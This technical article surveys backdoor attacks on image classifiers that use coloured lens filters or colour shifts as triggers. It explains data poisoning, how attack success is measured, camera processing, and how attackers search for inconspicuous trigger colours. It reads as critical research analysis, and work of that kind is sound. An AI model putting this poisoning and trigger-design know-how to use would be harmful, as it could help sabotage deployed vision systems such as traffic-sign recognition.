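# Coloured filters as physical triggers for backdoors in image classifiers

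## Backdoors in image classifiers and how their success is measured

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary images, but it gives an image with the trigger a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Early attacks used a small patch of pixels as the trigger. The trigger can also be a tint across the whole image, produced by placing a coloured filter in front of the camera. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed physical attacks of this sort with RGB (red, green and blue) filters in *Kaleidoscope*.

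### How a few relabelled images implant a backdoor

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each possible class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs the network on pictures with known labels, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's scores depart from the labels) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The network ends up relying on whatever features of the pictures predict the labels, and the training procedure does not check whether the developer would approve of those features.

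In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a single bright pixel is enough to exploit this. They first used MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. That corner is always dark in the genuine images, so the bright pixel predicted the false label perfectly. They repeated the experiment for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the altered copies. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the false label at most 0.09% of the time. The backdoored networks kept the standard architecture and differed only in their weights.

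The training objective shows why the two behaviours can live side by side. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write it as a sum of two parts, a "clean loss" and an "attack loss". In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the weights of the network f that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(T(xⱼ)), t)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single image. The first sum runs over the clean images xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second runs over the poisoned samples, where T applies the trigger and t is the target class. For a pixel patch, T overwrites a few pixels, and for a colour shift, it adds the same vector to the colour value of every pixel. Since x and T(x) differ, a network with enough capacity can make both sums small at once. The first sum keeps its accuracy on clean images high.

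The developer does not need to write the second sum or know about it, because an ordinary training program adds up the loss over every image it receives. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) splits this total in two only to show the poisoned part separately.

An adversarial example can produce the same wrong answer from a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker computes a small change to an input that exploits mistakes the model already makes. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because the purpose of a neural network is to recognise properties of an input and treat it specially. Both kinds of attack can use colour. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Color Backdoor* that adversarial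 colour attacks compute a shift for one given image against a clean model, whereas a colour backdoor uses one shift that works on any image but requires poisoning the training data first.

### Digital and physical triggers

A digital trigger is an edit to the image file. To use one against a running system, the attacker must be able to alter images between the camera and the classifier, which Wenger and colleagues consider a rather strong assumption. A physical trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, sunglasses on a face or a filter over the lens, is in the scene or on the camera before the image is taken.

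BadNets included an early test of a physical trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network on images with a yellow square added digitally, then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does. Unlike a pixel patch added to a file, a physical trigger looks slightly different to the model each time because viewpoint, distance and lighting vary. The 2021 preprint of Guo and colleagues' overview therefore makes robustness to such changes a separate requirement for physical attacks.

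### Wrong labels and right ones

The poisoned samples in BadNets carry false labels, an approach called dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that a person who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily such samples can be found. They hid 100 poisoned samples among 50,000 training images, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

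Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so wrong labels don't give the attack away. Simply adding a trigger to these images hardly works. When Turner and colleagues put the BadNets patch on correctly labelled images, only one class passed 50% attack success, even with 25% poisoning. They argued that a network can easily classify a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the bird, so it doesn't need to use the patch. The attack worked when they first distorted the poisoned images just enough to make them hard for a network to classify, while a person would still accept the label.

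*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states the usual view that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data and are less effective. One exception is *Narcissus* (2022), which describes a clean-label attack that succeeds with poisoned samples amounting to 0.05% of the training set. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), Dao, Le and colleagues observed that the physical attacks of the time still depended on wrong labels. *Color Backdoor* depends on them too. A natural-looking tint may keep an inspector from noticing that a picture has been altered, but a tinted stop sign labelled "speed limit" is still mislabelled.

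### Two kinds of attacker

Research on backdoors mostly assumes one of two attackers, and a result obtained for one need not hold for the other.

The first is a malicious data supplier, who releases or sells a dataset containing some poisoned samples. A developer downloads it and trains a model. The supplier can change images and, in a dirty-label attack, labels, but does not control the training. Jiang and colleagues assume in *Color Backdoor* that the supplier also knows nothing about the victim's model, and so must test triggers on a surrogate, a model of the supplier's own. Other papers assume the attacker knows more. Turner and colleagues, for example, mostly let the attacker know the architecture and the training procedure. The developer has the dataset and can search it for poisoned images, and can also examine the trained model.

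The second attacker controls the training. This may be a contractor hired to train the model, or someone who publishes a ready-made model for others to adapt. The attacker chooses the data, labels, loss function and settings, and can also edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues model the customer as testing the delivered network on private images and accepting it if it is accurate enough. A backdoored network passes this test because the private images do not contain the trigger. Some customers can also inspect the weights, while others can only submit images and see the predictions. Neither group sees the training set, so they cannot use defences that filter it.

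*Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a colour-filter attack and, like *Color Backdoor*, assumes that the attacker supplies training data. Unlike a purely digital attack, it also requires somebody to fix the filter to the vehicle's camera. The attacker therefore has little control over training but has physical access to the device afterwards.

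### Clean accuracy, poisoning rate and attack success rate

Papers on backdoors report three numbers, and each hides a choice about what to count.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. It means little without an honestly trained model for comparison, and an average can hide a large drop in one class. In the traffic-sign experiments of BadNets, the honestly trained network averaged 90.0% and the network with a bomb-shaped sticker as its trigger averaged 87.1%. Accuracy fell much further on speed-limit signs, the target class, from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who tested each class separately might well have noticed.

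The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and one class is "speed limit". An attacker who poisons 5% of the set tints 500 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as "speed limit". That label now covers 1,500 images, a third of which are poisoned.

Papers calculate the poisoning rate in different ways. If the attacker adds 500 images to the 10,000 instead of altering 500 of them, Wenger and colleagues would divide by the enlarged set and get 4.8%, while Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), divide by the original set and get 5%. The difference is trivial at low rates but grows as the rate rises, and 50% by the second method is 33% by the first. Abad and colleagues list rates from 0.5% to 50% in earlier attack papers. *Color Backdoor*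 and the traffic-sign filter attack both use 5%, while Wenger and colleagues, with physical objects as triggers, needed 15 to 25%. In experiments with patches, Abad and colleagues found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoning rate. That may favour colour triggers, which cover every pixel, though Abad and colleagues did not test colour shifts of the whole image.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. The test must leave out images that already belong to that class. For example, if the target class is "speed limit", a tinted test set of 1,000 images with 100 per class would include 100 speed-limit signs. A model with no backdoor that classified every tinted image correctly would still have an ASR of 10% if those signs were counted. The table assumes that the model still labels those 100 signs correctly.

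| Images from the other nine classes labelled "speed limit" | ASR over those 900 images | Figure over all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 45 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 450 | 50% | 55% |
| 855 | 95% | 95.5% |

Counting test images that already belong to the target class raises a strong attack's measured success rate by half a percentage point. The error matters more when success rates are low, as when researchers test whether a defence has removed a backdoor or whether another colour also activates it. Turner and colleagues exclude these images in their formula, and Guo and colleagues leave them out of their test set. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), does not exclude them. Wenger and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of about 10% with no trigger in a face-recognition task with ten people,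 probably because they counted the target person's own photographs.

Even a correctly calculated attack success rate (ASR) can include errors that the backdoor did not cause. Gu and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network that had no backdoor, and its accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs had a yellow square on them. A filter over the lens may degrade images in the same way, so a careful test also runs the triggered images through a clean model and counts how many it assigns to the target class.

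In the traffic-sign filter attack, Jiang and colleagues want the lens to change the label of one category of sign and no others. The success rate must therefore be the share of signs in that category that the classifier assigns to the target class, and accuracy on the other signs, seen through the same lens, needs to be measured separately. The paper defines success only in terms of triggered samples in general.

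### The datasets

Work on colour triggers often uses five image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is far larger, with higher-resolution photographs in many more classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. TSRD, a Chinese traffic-sign database, is much smaller. *Recent Advances in Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that it has 6,164 images in 58 classes.

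The same poisoning rate or ASR can mean different things on different datasets. Poisoning 5% of the training images takes 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 but about 300 at most on TSRD. Mistakenly including the target class when calculating the ASR raises it by up to ten percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only about one on CIFAR-100. A colour trigger that works on CIFAR-10 might also work better or worse on road signs, because colour is part of a sign's meaning (red for a prohibition, blue for an instruction), whereas a truck can be any colour.

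## What a coloured filter does to an image

Papers on colour triggers usually describe a tint as a change to the pixel values in an image file. A coloured filter instead changes the light entering the camera, which then processes the image before saving it. Some of that processing is meant to remove colour casts (tints over the whole picture), so a real tint can differ a good deal from a simulated one.

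### From the scene to the sensor

Light leaves the sun or a lamp with a certain power at each wavelength. A surface reflects part of it, the filter passes part of what the surface reflects, and the sensor responds to the rest more strongly at some wavelengths than at others. Finlayson and Zhu (2020), in *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric*, give the standard formula for a matt surface and treat a filter as one more factor in it. With the filter included, the response of channel k (red, green or blue) is

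ρₖ = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) F(λ) Qₖ(λ) dλ

Here λ is the wavelength, and the integral runs over visible light, from about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm). E is the power of the illumination, S the fraction of light the surface reflects, F the fraction the filter transmits, and Qₖ the sensitivity of the channel. The response is linear, so twice the light gives twice the signal.

Stray reflections in the glass aside, a filter can only lower the three responses or leave them unchanged, because F is never greater than 1. E and F appear only as a product, so an orange filter over the lens produces the same sensor signal as orange filters over every light source in the scene.

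If each channel responds to a single wavelength λₖ, the integral simplifies, and the filter multiplies every pixel in the channel by the same gain, gₖ = F(λₖ). *Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* (2016) cites several studies that found one gain per channel was enough to simulate a change in the colour of the light.

Using one gain per channel is an approximation. A real channel typically responds over more than 100 nm, according to *Camera Calibration for Daylight Specular-Point Locus* (2017), and its gain is an average of F over that band, weighted by the light from the surface. Suppose the red channel responds equally at 580 and 620 nm and nowhere else, and the filter passes 20% of the light at 580 nm and 90% at 620 nm. Under even illumination, a grey surface has a red gain of 0.55. The gain is 0.80 for a red surface that reflects 10%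 at 580 nm and 60% at 620 nm, and 0.34 for a green surface that reflects 40% and 10%. The approximation works well for pale filters whose transmission changes slowly with wavelength, but badly for deeply coloured filters with a sharp cut-off.

### From the sensor to the file

A camera's sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electrical charge and do not distinguish colours. A mosaic of tiny filters, usually arranged in the Bayer pattern, covers the grid so that each photodiode records only red, green or blue. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, describe what a typical camera does next. It subtracts the black level, a small signal that the sensor gives even in darkness, and estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels. White balance then divides each channel by an estimate of the colour of the light.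 A 3×3 matrix converts the sensor's colours into standard ones, and lookup tables adjust them for appearance. Gamma encoding, a curve that brightens dark tones, spaces the levels more evenly for the eye. Finally, the camera compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG.

The matrix mixes the channels, and some of its entries are usually negative. Suppose the red output is 1.6 times the sensor's red, minus 0.4 times its green, minus 0.2 times its blue. A grey surface with 0.20 in every channel has a red output of 0.20. A filter that halves only the green light raises this to 0.24. So although a filter only removes light, it can slightly increase one of the three stored values.

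Without the matrix, multiplying a linear value by a gain g also multiplies its gamma-encoded value by a constant. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes gamma compression as a power law. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a common approximation, a linear value L becomes L^(1/2.2), and gL becomes g^(1/2.2) × L^(1/2.2). Halving the light therefore lowers the stored value by only 27%.

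### Gain, colour shift and photo filter

In their traffic-sign filter attack, Jiang and colleagues explain that a lens absorbs some wavelengths and transmits others. However, they simulate it as x + t, where x is the clean image and t is a vector with a value between 0 and 0.15 for each channel, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This colour shift adds the same amount to a channel at every pixel, whereas a gain would multiply each pixel's value.

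An orange-brown surface with linear values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 for red, green and blue has gamma-encoded values of 0.730, 0.481 and 0.256, which an 8-bit file stores as 186, 123 and 65. An orange filter with gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the linear values to 0.45, 0.12 and 0.02, and the file then stores 177, 97 and 43. An orange shift instead adds 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 to the original encoded values, raising them to 0.850, 0.541 and 0.276, which are stored as 217, 138 and 70. The table also includes a black pixel and a nearly white one, with exposure and white balance fixed.

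| Pixel | Original (R, G, B) | With the filter | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 31, 15, 5 |
| Orange-brown | 186, 123, 65 | 177, 97, 43 | 217, 138, 70 |
| Nearly white | 243, 243, 243 | 232, 193, 160 | 255, 255, 248 |

The filter leaves black unchanged and tints white the most. The shift turns black into a dark brown, but most of its tint disappears on the nearly white pixel because the red and green values would exceed the maximum of 255 and are clipped to it.

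Jiang and colleagues obtained the main results of *Color Backdoor* by applying the shift in LUV, a colour space with one component for lightness and two for colour. A constant shift in LUV is not constant in RGB, so the change is even less like the effect of a glass filter. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) compares six colour spaces. On CIFAR-10, the RGB shift has the lowest attack success rate, 90.32%, against 97.55% for LUV. On GTSRB the two are almost level, at 99.34% and 99.70%. None of the six spaces makes a shift equivalent to a gain, as a logarithmic space would, because log(gx) = log g + log x.

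The photo filters in social-media apps are programs, and *Color Backdoor* lists Instagram filters among earlier backdoor triggers. These programs can adjust the brightness curve of each channel separately, for example to fade blacks or to tint shadows blue and highlights orange. Cameras produce their "vivid" or "portrait" styles in a similar way, using a lookup table that assigns a new colour to each old one. Neither a single gain or shift nor a glass filter can reproduce an arbitrary table. Gong and colleagues call the trigger in *Kaleidoscope* "RGB filter operations", which could describe a gain, a shift or a lookup table.

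### How far automatic exposure reconciles them

A filter darkens the picture, and a camera on automatic responds with a longer exposure. Many autoexposure methods compare the average brightness of the sensor image with a target (Tedla, Yang and Brown, 2023, *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes*). Because the sensor is linear, they can correct the exposure by multiplying it by the target divided by the current average. The target is typically between 0.18 and 0.23 on the sensor's linear scale, or roughly 0.5 after gamma encoding.

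On a grey scene, the orange filter with gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 cuts the average of the three channels to 63%. The camera compensates with a factor of 1.58, so the overall gains become 1.42, 0.95 and 0.63. A mid-grey pixel stored as 0.50 in each channel changes to 0.59 in red, 0.49 in green and 0.41 in blue, with the rise in red coming from the camera's compensation, since the filter adds no light.

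However, exposure cannot raise all three channels at once if the camera holds their average fixed, so at least one overall gain must be 1 or less. The shifts that Jiang and colleagues allow in the traffic-sign attack never lower any channel. At the top of their range, 0.15 in every channel, a stored 0.50 becomes 0.65, which takes about 1.8 times as much light. Automatic exposure would counteract this change. The orange shift of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 can therefore match a real filter only after its average, about 0.07, is subtracted from every channel. That leaves more red, less blue and almost the same green, much like the mid-grey pixel behind the orange filter.

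Even then, the match holds only for mid-tones. Adding 0.12 multiplies a stored value of 0.5 by 1.24 and a stored value of 0.1 by 2.2, and no single exposure time produces both changes. An attack success rate measured on shifted images therefore describes the effect of a different distortion from the one a lens produces.

*Color Backdoor* also starts its search from positive values, between 0 and 0.5 for each component. The physical demonstration in its appendix used a phone's flashlight instead of a filter and reached an attack success rate above 98%. A flashlight adds light, so it can raise all three channels if the exposure stays fixed, but it brightens each surface in proportion to how much light the surface reflects, and a perfectly black surface stays black. The demonstration therefore reproduces neither a filter nor a uniform shift.

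### How white balance can cancel a filter

Automatic white balance deals with the colour that exposure leaves behind. One simple method, the grey-world algorithm, assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. In *Effects of the retina-inspired light intensity encoding on color discrimination performance* (2026), it takes the form

Xₖ = (128 / μₖ) Iₖ

where Iₖ is a pixel's value in channel k and μₖ is the average of that channel over the image. After this step every channel averages 128, about the middle of the 8-bit scale. Now let a filter multiply each value in the channel by gₖ. The average changes by the same factor, so

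X′ₖ = (128 / gₖμₖ) × gₖIₖ = Xₖ

The algorithm removes the filter's effect completely, as long as no values clip. This works even if the scene doesn't average to grey. In a green forest, for example, the algorithm produces the wrong colours, but it produces the same ones with or without the filter.

Other versions leave green unchanged and scale red and blue to match it, as *CLCC* (2021) does. If the camera estimates the colour of the filtered light correctly, the tint again disappears. The picture stays darker by the green gain, which a longer exposure offsets.

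A colour shift doesn't cancel. Putting Iₖ + tₖ and μₖ + tₖ into the grey-world formula gives

X′ₖ − 128 = (μₖ / (μₖ + tₖ)) × (Xₖ − 128)

so each channel keeps its average of 128 but loses contrast. With a channel average of 0.5, a shift of 0.12 reduces the red contrast to 81% of its former value, while a shift of 0.02 leaves the blue contrast at 96%. Dark areas keep a reddish tinge and bright ones turn slightly cyan. In practice a simulated shift often escapes the camera's correction altogether, since researchers add it to finished photographs. A real filter has to get its tint through the white balance first. (A defender can also apply white balance to the finished file.)

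Real cameras do not fully cancel a filter's tint, for several reasons. The simplest is that the user can switch off automatic white balance. Delbracio and colleagues describe presets for sunlight, incandescent lamps and fluorescent lamps, and with any of these the filter's tint stays in the picture. Automatic methods also differ. *The Past and the Present of the Color Checker Dataset Misuse* (2019) lists many, including some that restrict the range of lights they consider. Hardly any ordinary lamps are deep green or magenta, so such a method would probably correct a deep green filter only partly.

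Clipping also prevents white balance from fully undoing the filter. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) models a real camera with an exposure factor and a ceiling of 1 on every channel. Behind the orange filter, with the longer exposure, a nearly white surface of 0.90 would reach 1.28 in red, but the sensor records 1. If white balance then divides by the correct overall gains, the result is 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90, a pale cyan. Each channel also responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so a filter can weaken the red of a green leaf more than the red of a brick, and no single correction restores both. White balance amplifies noise along with the signal, by 2.5 times in a channel that the filter cut to 40%.

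A network might in principle learn such leftovers as a trigger. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, built a backdoor that responds to photographs from one phone, using the traces left by its sensor, demosaicing, white balance and compression. Conventional backdoor attacks failed with standard networks on their 21,500 images, so they designed a special network to pick up the traces and then transferred its behaviour to an ordinary one. This method requires control over training, so an attacker who only supplies data would do better with a tint that is still visible after white balance.

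### Why a network can learn a tint

Jiang and colleagues base *Color Backdoor* on a difference between people and networks. They cite earlier findings, which they do not test themselves, that people tend to recognise objects by shape more than by colour. For example, people still recognise a stop sign at sunset. This helps to explain why an inspector may accept a tinted picture, but not why a network would link the tint to a label. For that, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, the journal version by Jiang, Li and colleagues, points to the wider range of information, including colour, that networks learn from images.

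The arithmetic of a typical network makes a uniform tint easy to detect. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and, at each position, multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. Let the weights in one grid sum to s_R, s_G and s_B over the three channels. A colour shift t then changes the output by

s_R t_R + s_G t_G + s_B t_B

at every position away from the border. A grid whose weights sum to zero in each channel, such as a pure edge detector, gives the same output as before, but other grids do not. Many networks average over all positions before they compute the final scores. Averaging blurs the details of the scene and keeps a constant offset. A gain has a less even effect, since it changes bright pixels more than dark ones, but it alters the balance between the channels wherever there is light. If nearly all the training images with that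 balance carry the target label, relying on it reduces the loss.

The same attack also works without colour. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.31% on the greyscale digits of MNIST, with a small uniform change in brightness as the trigger. This would be a poor trigger through a real camera, because automatic exposure evens out overall brightness.

Networks without a backdoor can also react to colour casts. *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) collects examples of pre-trained networks that fail on photographs with the wrong white balance. This is one more reason to also run filtered images through a clean model.

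Jiang and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) to examine which parts of an image influenced their backdoored model's predictions. LIME hides different combinations of patches in an image, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each patch contributed. The patches that mattered lay on the object in the clean image but covered the whole picture in the triggered one. They conclude that the model recognises triggered images by the colour shift.

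The map fits that conclusion but is weak evidence by itself, because it shows only one pair of images, and the journal version also shows only one pair. The result can also depend on how LIME hides a patch. Filling the patch with black removes its tint, but filling it with its own average colour keeps the tint and removes the detail. *Color Backdoor* also contains a map that suggests the opposite. Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal gradients to mark influential regions, highlighted the centre of the image with and without the trigger. Jiang and colleagues present this as a sign that the attack evades Grad-CAM, which is used to find small, unusual regions. They may be right, but the two methods still give different results for where the same kind of trigger acts.

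The attack success rate (ASR) is stronger evidence that the model uses the tint. A triggered test image differs from its clean version only in its tint, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoored model assigned 97.55% of the triggered images to the target class. The ASR does not show whether the model needs the tint across the whole image or just in the middle. Tinting only part of each test image and measuring the ASR as that part grows would test this.

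## How attackers choose the trigger colour

Before anyone searched for a trigger colour, researchers used ready-made effects from photo apps. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained models with two Instagram filters as triggers to test their scanner for backdoored models. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, in the style of a 1980s fashion photograph. Gotham makes it black and white with high contrast and a bluish undertone. Both filters change the pixels differently in each image instead of adding a fixed pattern. With 1%, 9% and 50% poisoned samples, Liu and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99% and no loss of clean accuracy.

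A popular photo effect can be hard for a network to learn. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that replaces a small part of a trained network with a subnetwork that recognises the trigger. A modified Gotham filter, which includes interpolation and sharpening, was harder for the subnetwork to learn than the other triggers tested, and its responses to clean and filtered images overlapped. Liu and colleagues had no such trouble, possibly because they trained whole networks, which have far more channels than the subnetwork's three.

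Later papers use the photo filter as a baseline, which they call "Filter". In *Color Backdoor*, it reached an ASR of 99.14% on CIFAR-10, 98.83% on CIFAR-100 and 99.17% on GTSRB. The colour shift that Jiang and colleagues found by searching reached 97.55%, 96.27% and 99.70%, so the ready-made filter did better on both CIFAR datasets. They argue for their own trigger on the grounds that it looks more natural and survives image processing such as JPEG compression.

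### A filter fitted to the model

The Nashville and Gotham filters are the same whatever model the attacker targets. In the abstract of *Kaleidoscope*, Gong and colleagues describe a "model-dependent" algorithm that generates the filter to raise the attack success rate. They also add two constraints to the loss function to make the backdoored images more natural and less distorted.

The abstract gives no formulas for the filter or the constraints, and it does not specify whether the algorithm needs the victim's own model or only a surrogate. Gong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and VGG-Flower. The abstract describes the digital success rates as high but gives no figures.

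### Scoring a colour without the victim's model

In *Color Backdoor*, the attacker chooses a trigger by setting three numbers, one for each component of a colour shift. The shift must be large enough for a network to learn, but larger shifts make the picture less realistic. Jiang and colleagues therefore set limits on visible change and search within them for the shift that a network learns best.

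The obvious way to score a shift is to poison the dataset with it, train a model to the end and measure the ASR. This would take far too long for thousands of candidates, and the data supplier does not know the victim's model anyway. Jiang and colleagues borrow a shortcut from neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks, where the first few epochs (passes through the training data) give a fair forecast of the final result. They train a surrogate for five epochs and add up its loss on the poisoned samples:

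O(t) = Σ ℓ(fₛ(x + t), c)

Here fₛ is the surrogate, t the shift and c the target class. A low total means that the surrogate learned the tint quickly. The score is meaningful only if the surrogate also trains on clean images, since a model trained only on poisoned samples could learn to give the target class every time.

For each candidate colour shift, Jiang and colleagues also compare the tinted images with the originals using three similarity scores, and add a penalty for every score outside its limit. Any shift within all three limits ranks above any shift that breaks one. Shifts within the limits have no penalty and are ranked by lowest loss, so a fainter tint gains no advantage from being fainter. If stronger tints are easier to learn, the search will tend to end close to the limits, and the trigger's visibility will largely depend on where those limits are set.

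The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs the scores but not the surrogate's gradients. It starts with 200 random shifts, treated as points in three-dimensional space. In each round, every point continues partly in its previous direction and also moves towards the best position it has found and the best position any point has found. After 20 rounds, the best shift found becomes the trigger.

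### What the similarity limits allow

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how far the pixel values of two images differ, in decibels (dB). On a scale where 1 is the maximum value, it is

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS)

where RMS is the root-mean-square difference, the square root of the average squared difference over all pixels and channels. A higher PSNR means more similar images. Jiang and colleagues require at least 20 dB, and setting −20 log₁₀(RMS) to 20 gives an RMS of 10⁻¹, or 0.1. That is about 25 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. By comparison, a JPEG of good quality usually scores above 30 dB, which means an RMS below 0.032.

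A shift in RGB changes every pixel by the same amount as long as no values clip, so its RMS depends only on the shift itself:

RMS = √((t_R² + t_G² + t_B²) / 3)

The 20 dB limit therefore allows a shift of 0.1 in all three channels, or of 0.17 in a single channel. PSNR weights the channels equally, although the eye is most sensitive to green and least sensitive to blue. The standard formula for luminance gives green a weight of 0.7152, red 0.2126 and blue 0.0722. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses this formula in selecting images to poison. *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022) exploits the eye's low sensitivity to blue by making only the blue channel of a video flicker. Its researchers could hardly notice the flicker below an amplitude of 0.1.

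The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In its usual form, it multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for contrast and structure:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

The μ are the averages of the two windows, the σ² their variances and σ₁₂ their covariance, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Adding t to every pixel in a channel moves the average and leaves the variation alone. The second term is then exactly 1, and the formula shrinks to

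SSIM = 1 − t² / (μ² + (μ + t)² + c₁)

For a shift of 0.1, SSIM is 0.98 in a window with an average pixel value of 0.5 and 0.80 in a dark window with an average of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues require at least 0.9, so a shift of 0.1 fails only in windows with an average under about 0.17. A mid-grey window meets the requirement up to a shift of about 0.30, three times as much as the PSNR limit allows in all channels. SSIM was designed to detect structural damage, and a uniform tint causes almost none.

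Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance, so 0 means no difference. It passes both images through a pre-trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original, which makes it the only one of the three scores based directly on human opinion. The limit is 0.02, according to both *Appendix for Color Backdoor* and the table of settings in the journal version, although the running text of the journal version once gives 0.06. (The appendix also swaps the other two limits, printing 0.9 for PSNR and 20 for SSIM, which cannot exceed 1.)

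In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues loosened and tightened all three limits together and repeated the search on ImageNet, with shifts in the LUV colour space. The RMS column below gives their PSNR limits as RMS values.

| PSNR at least | RMS at most | SSIM at least | LPIPS at most | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 0.158 | 0.88 | 0.024 | 99.13% |
| 18 dB | 0.126 | 0.89 | 0.022 | 98.55% |
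| 20 dB | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 98.16% |
| 22 dB | 0.079 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 95.43% |
| 24 dB | 0.063 | 0.92 | 0.016 | 90.66% |

The attack succeeds less often as the tint gets fainter, which is consistent with the search making the tint as strong as the limits allow. But cutting the permitted RMS by more than a third lowers the success rate by only 7.5 percentage points. The three limits were changed together, so the results don't show which of them restricted the shift. The limits also apply to averages over the poisoned images, so a single image can change by more than the limit.

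### A genetic search for a lens colour

For the traffic-sign attack, Jiang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead of a swarm. It encodes each candidate lens colour as a string of bits and scores it by the loss of a surrogate model trained for five epochs. Candidates with better scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm splices the parents' strings together, then flips a few bits at random. With 200 candidates and 50 rounds, it makes about 10,000 evaluations.

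This search has no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS limit. To keep the tint inconspicuous, Jiang and colleagues rely on the cap of 0.15 per channel. If all three channels reach it, the RMS is also 0.15 and the PSNR is

−20 log₁₀(0.15) = 16.5 dB

The most extreme shift in the permitted range adds 0.15 to all three channels, which brightens the image without tinting it. Its squared error is 2.25 times what *Color Backdoor* allows. A shift of 0.15 in only one channel would pass, because its peak signal-to-noise ratio is 21.2 dB and the minimum is 20 dB. About a quarter of the shifts in the permitted range would fail.

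On simulated images, the attack worked about as well as *Color Backdoor*. With ResNet50, the attack success rate was 98.78% on TSRD and 98.43% on GTSRB. With VGG16, it was 97.65% on TSRD and 96.52% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy was 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points lower than for models without a backdoor.

The search took 47 minutes, or roughly 0.28 seconds per evaluation. That leaves little time for five epochs of training, so the algorithm may have trained on very few images or reused one surrogate for many candidates. A reused surrogate that has already learned one tint will give a low loss to similar tints, whether or not a new model would learn them easily. In the journal version of *Color Backdoor*, Jiang and colleagues describe training a surrogate for each candidate, and on CIFAR-10 that search took about 1.6 seconds per candidate.

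### Results by colour space and poisoning rate

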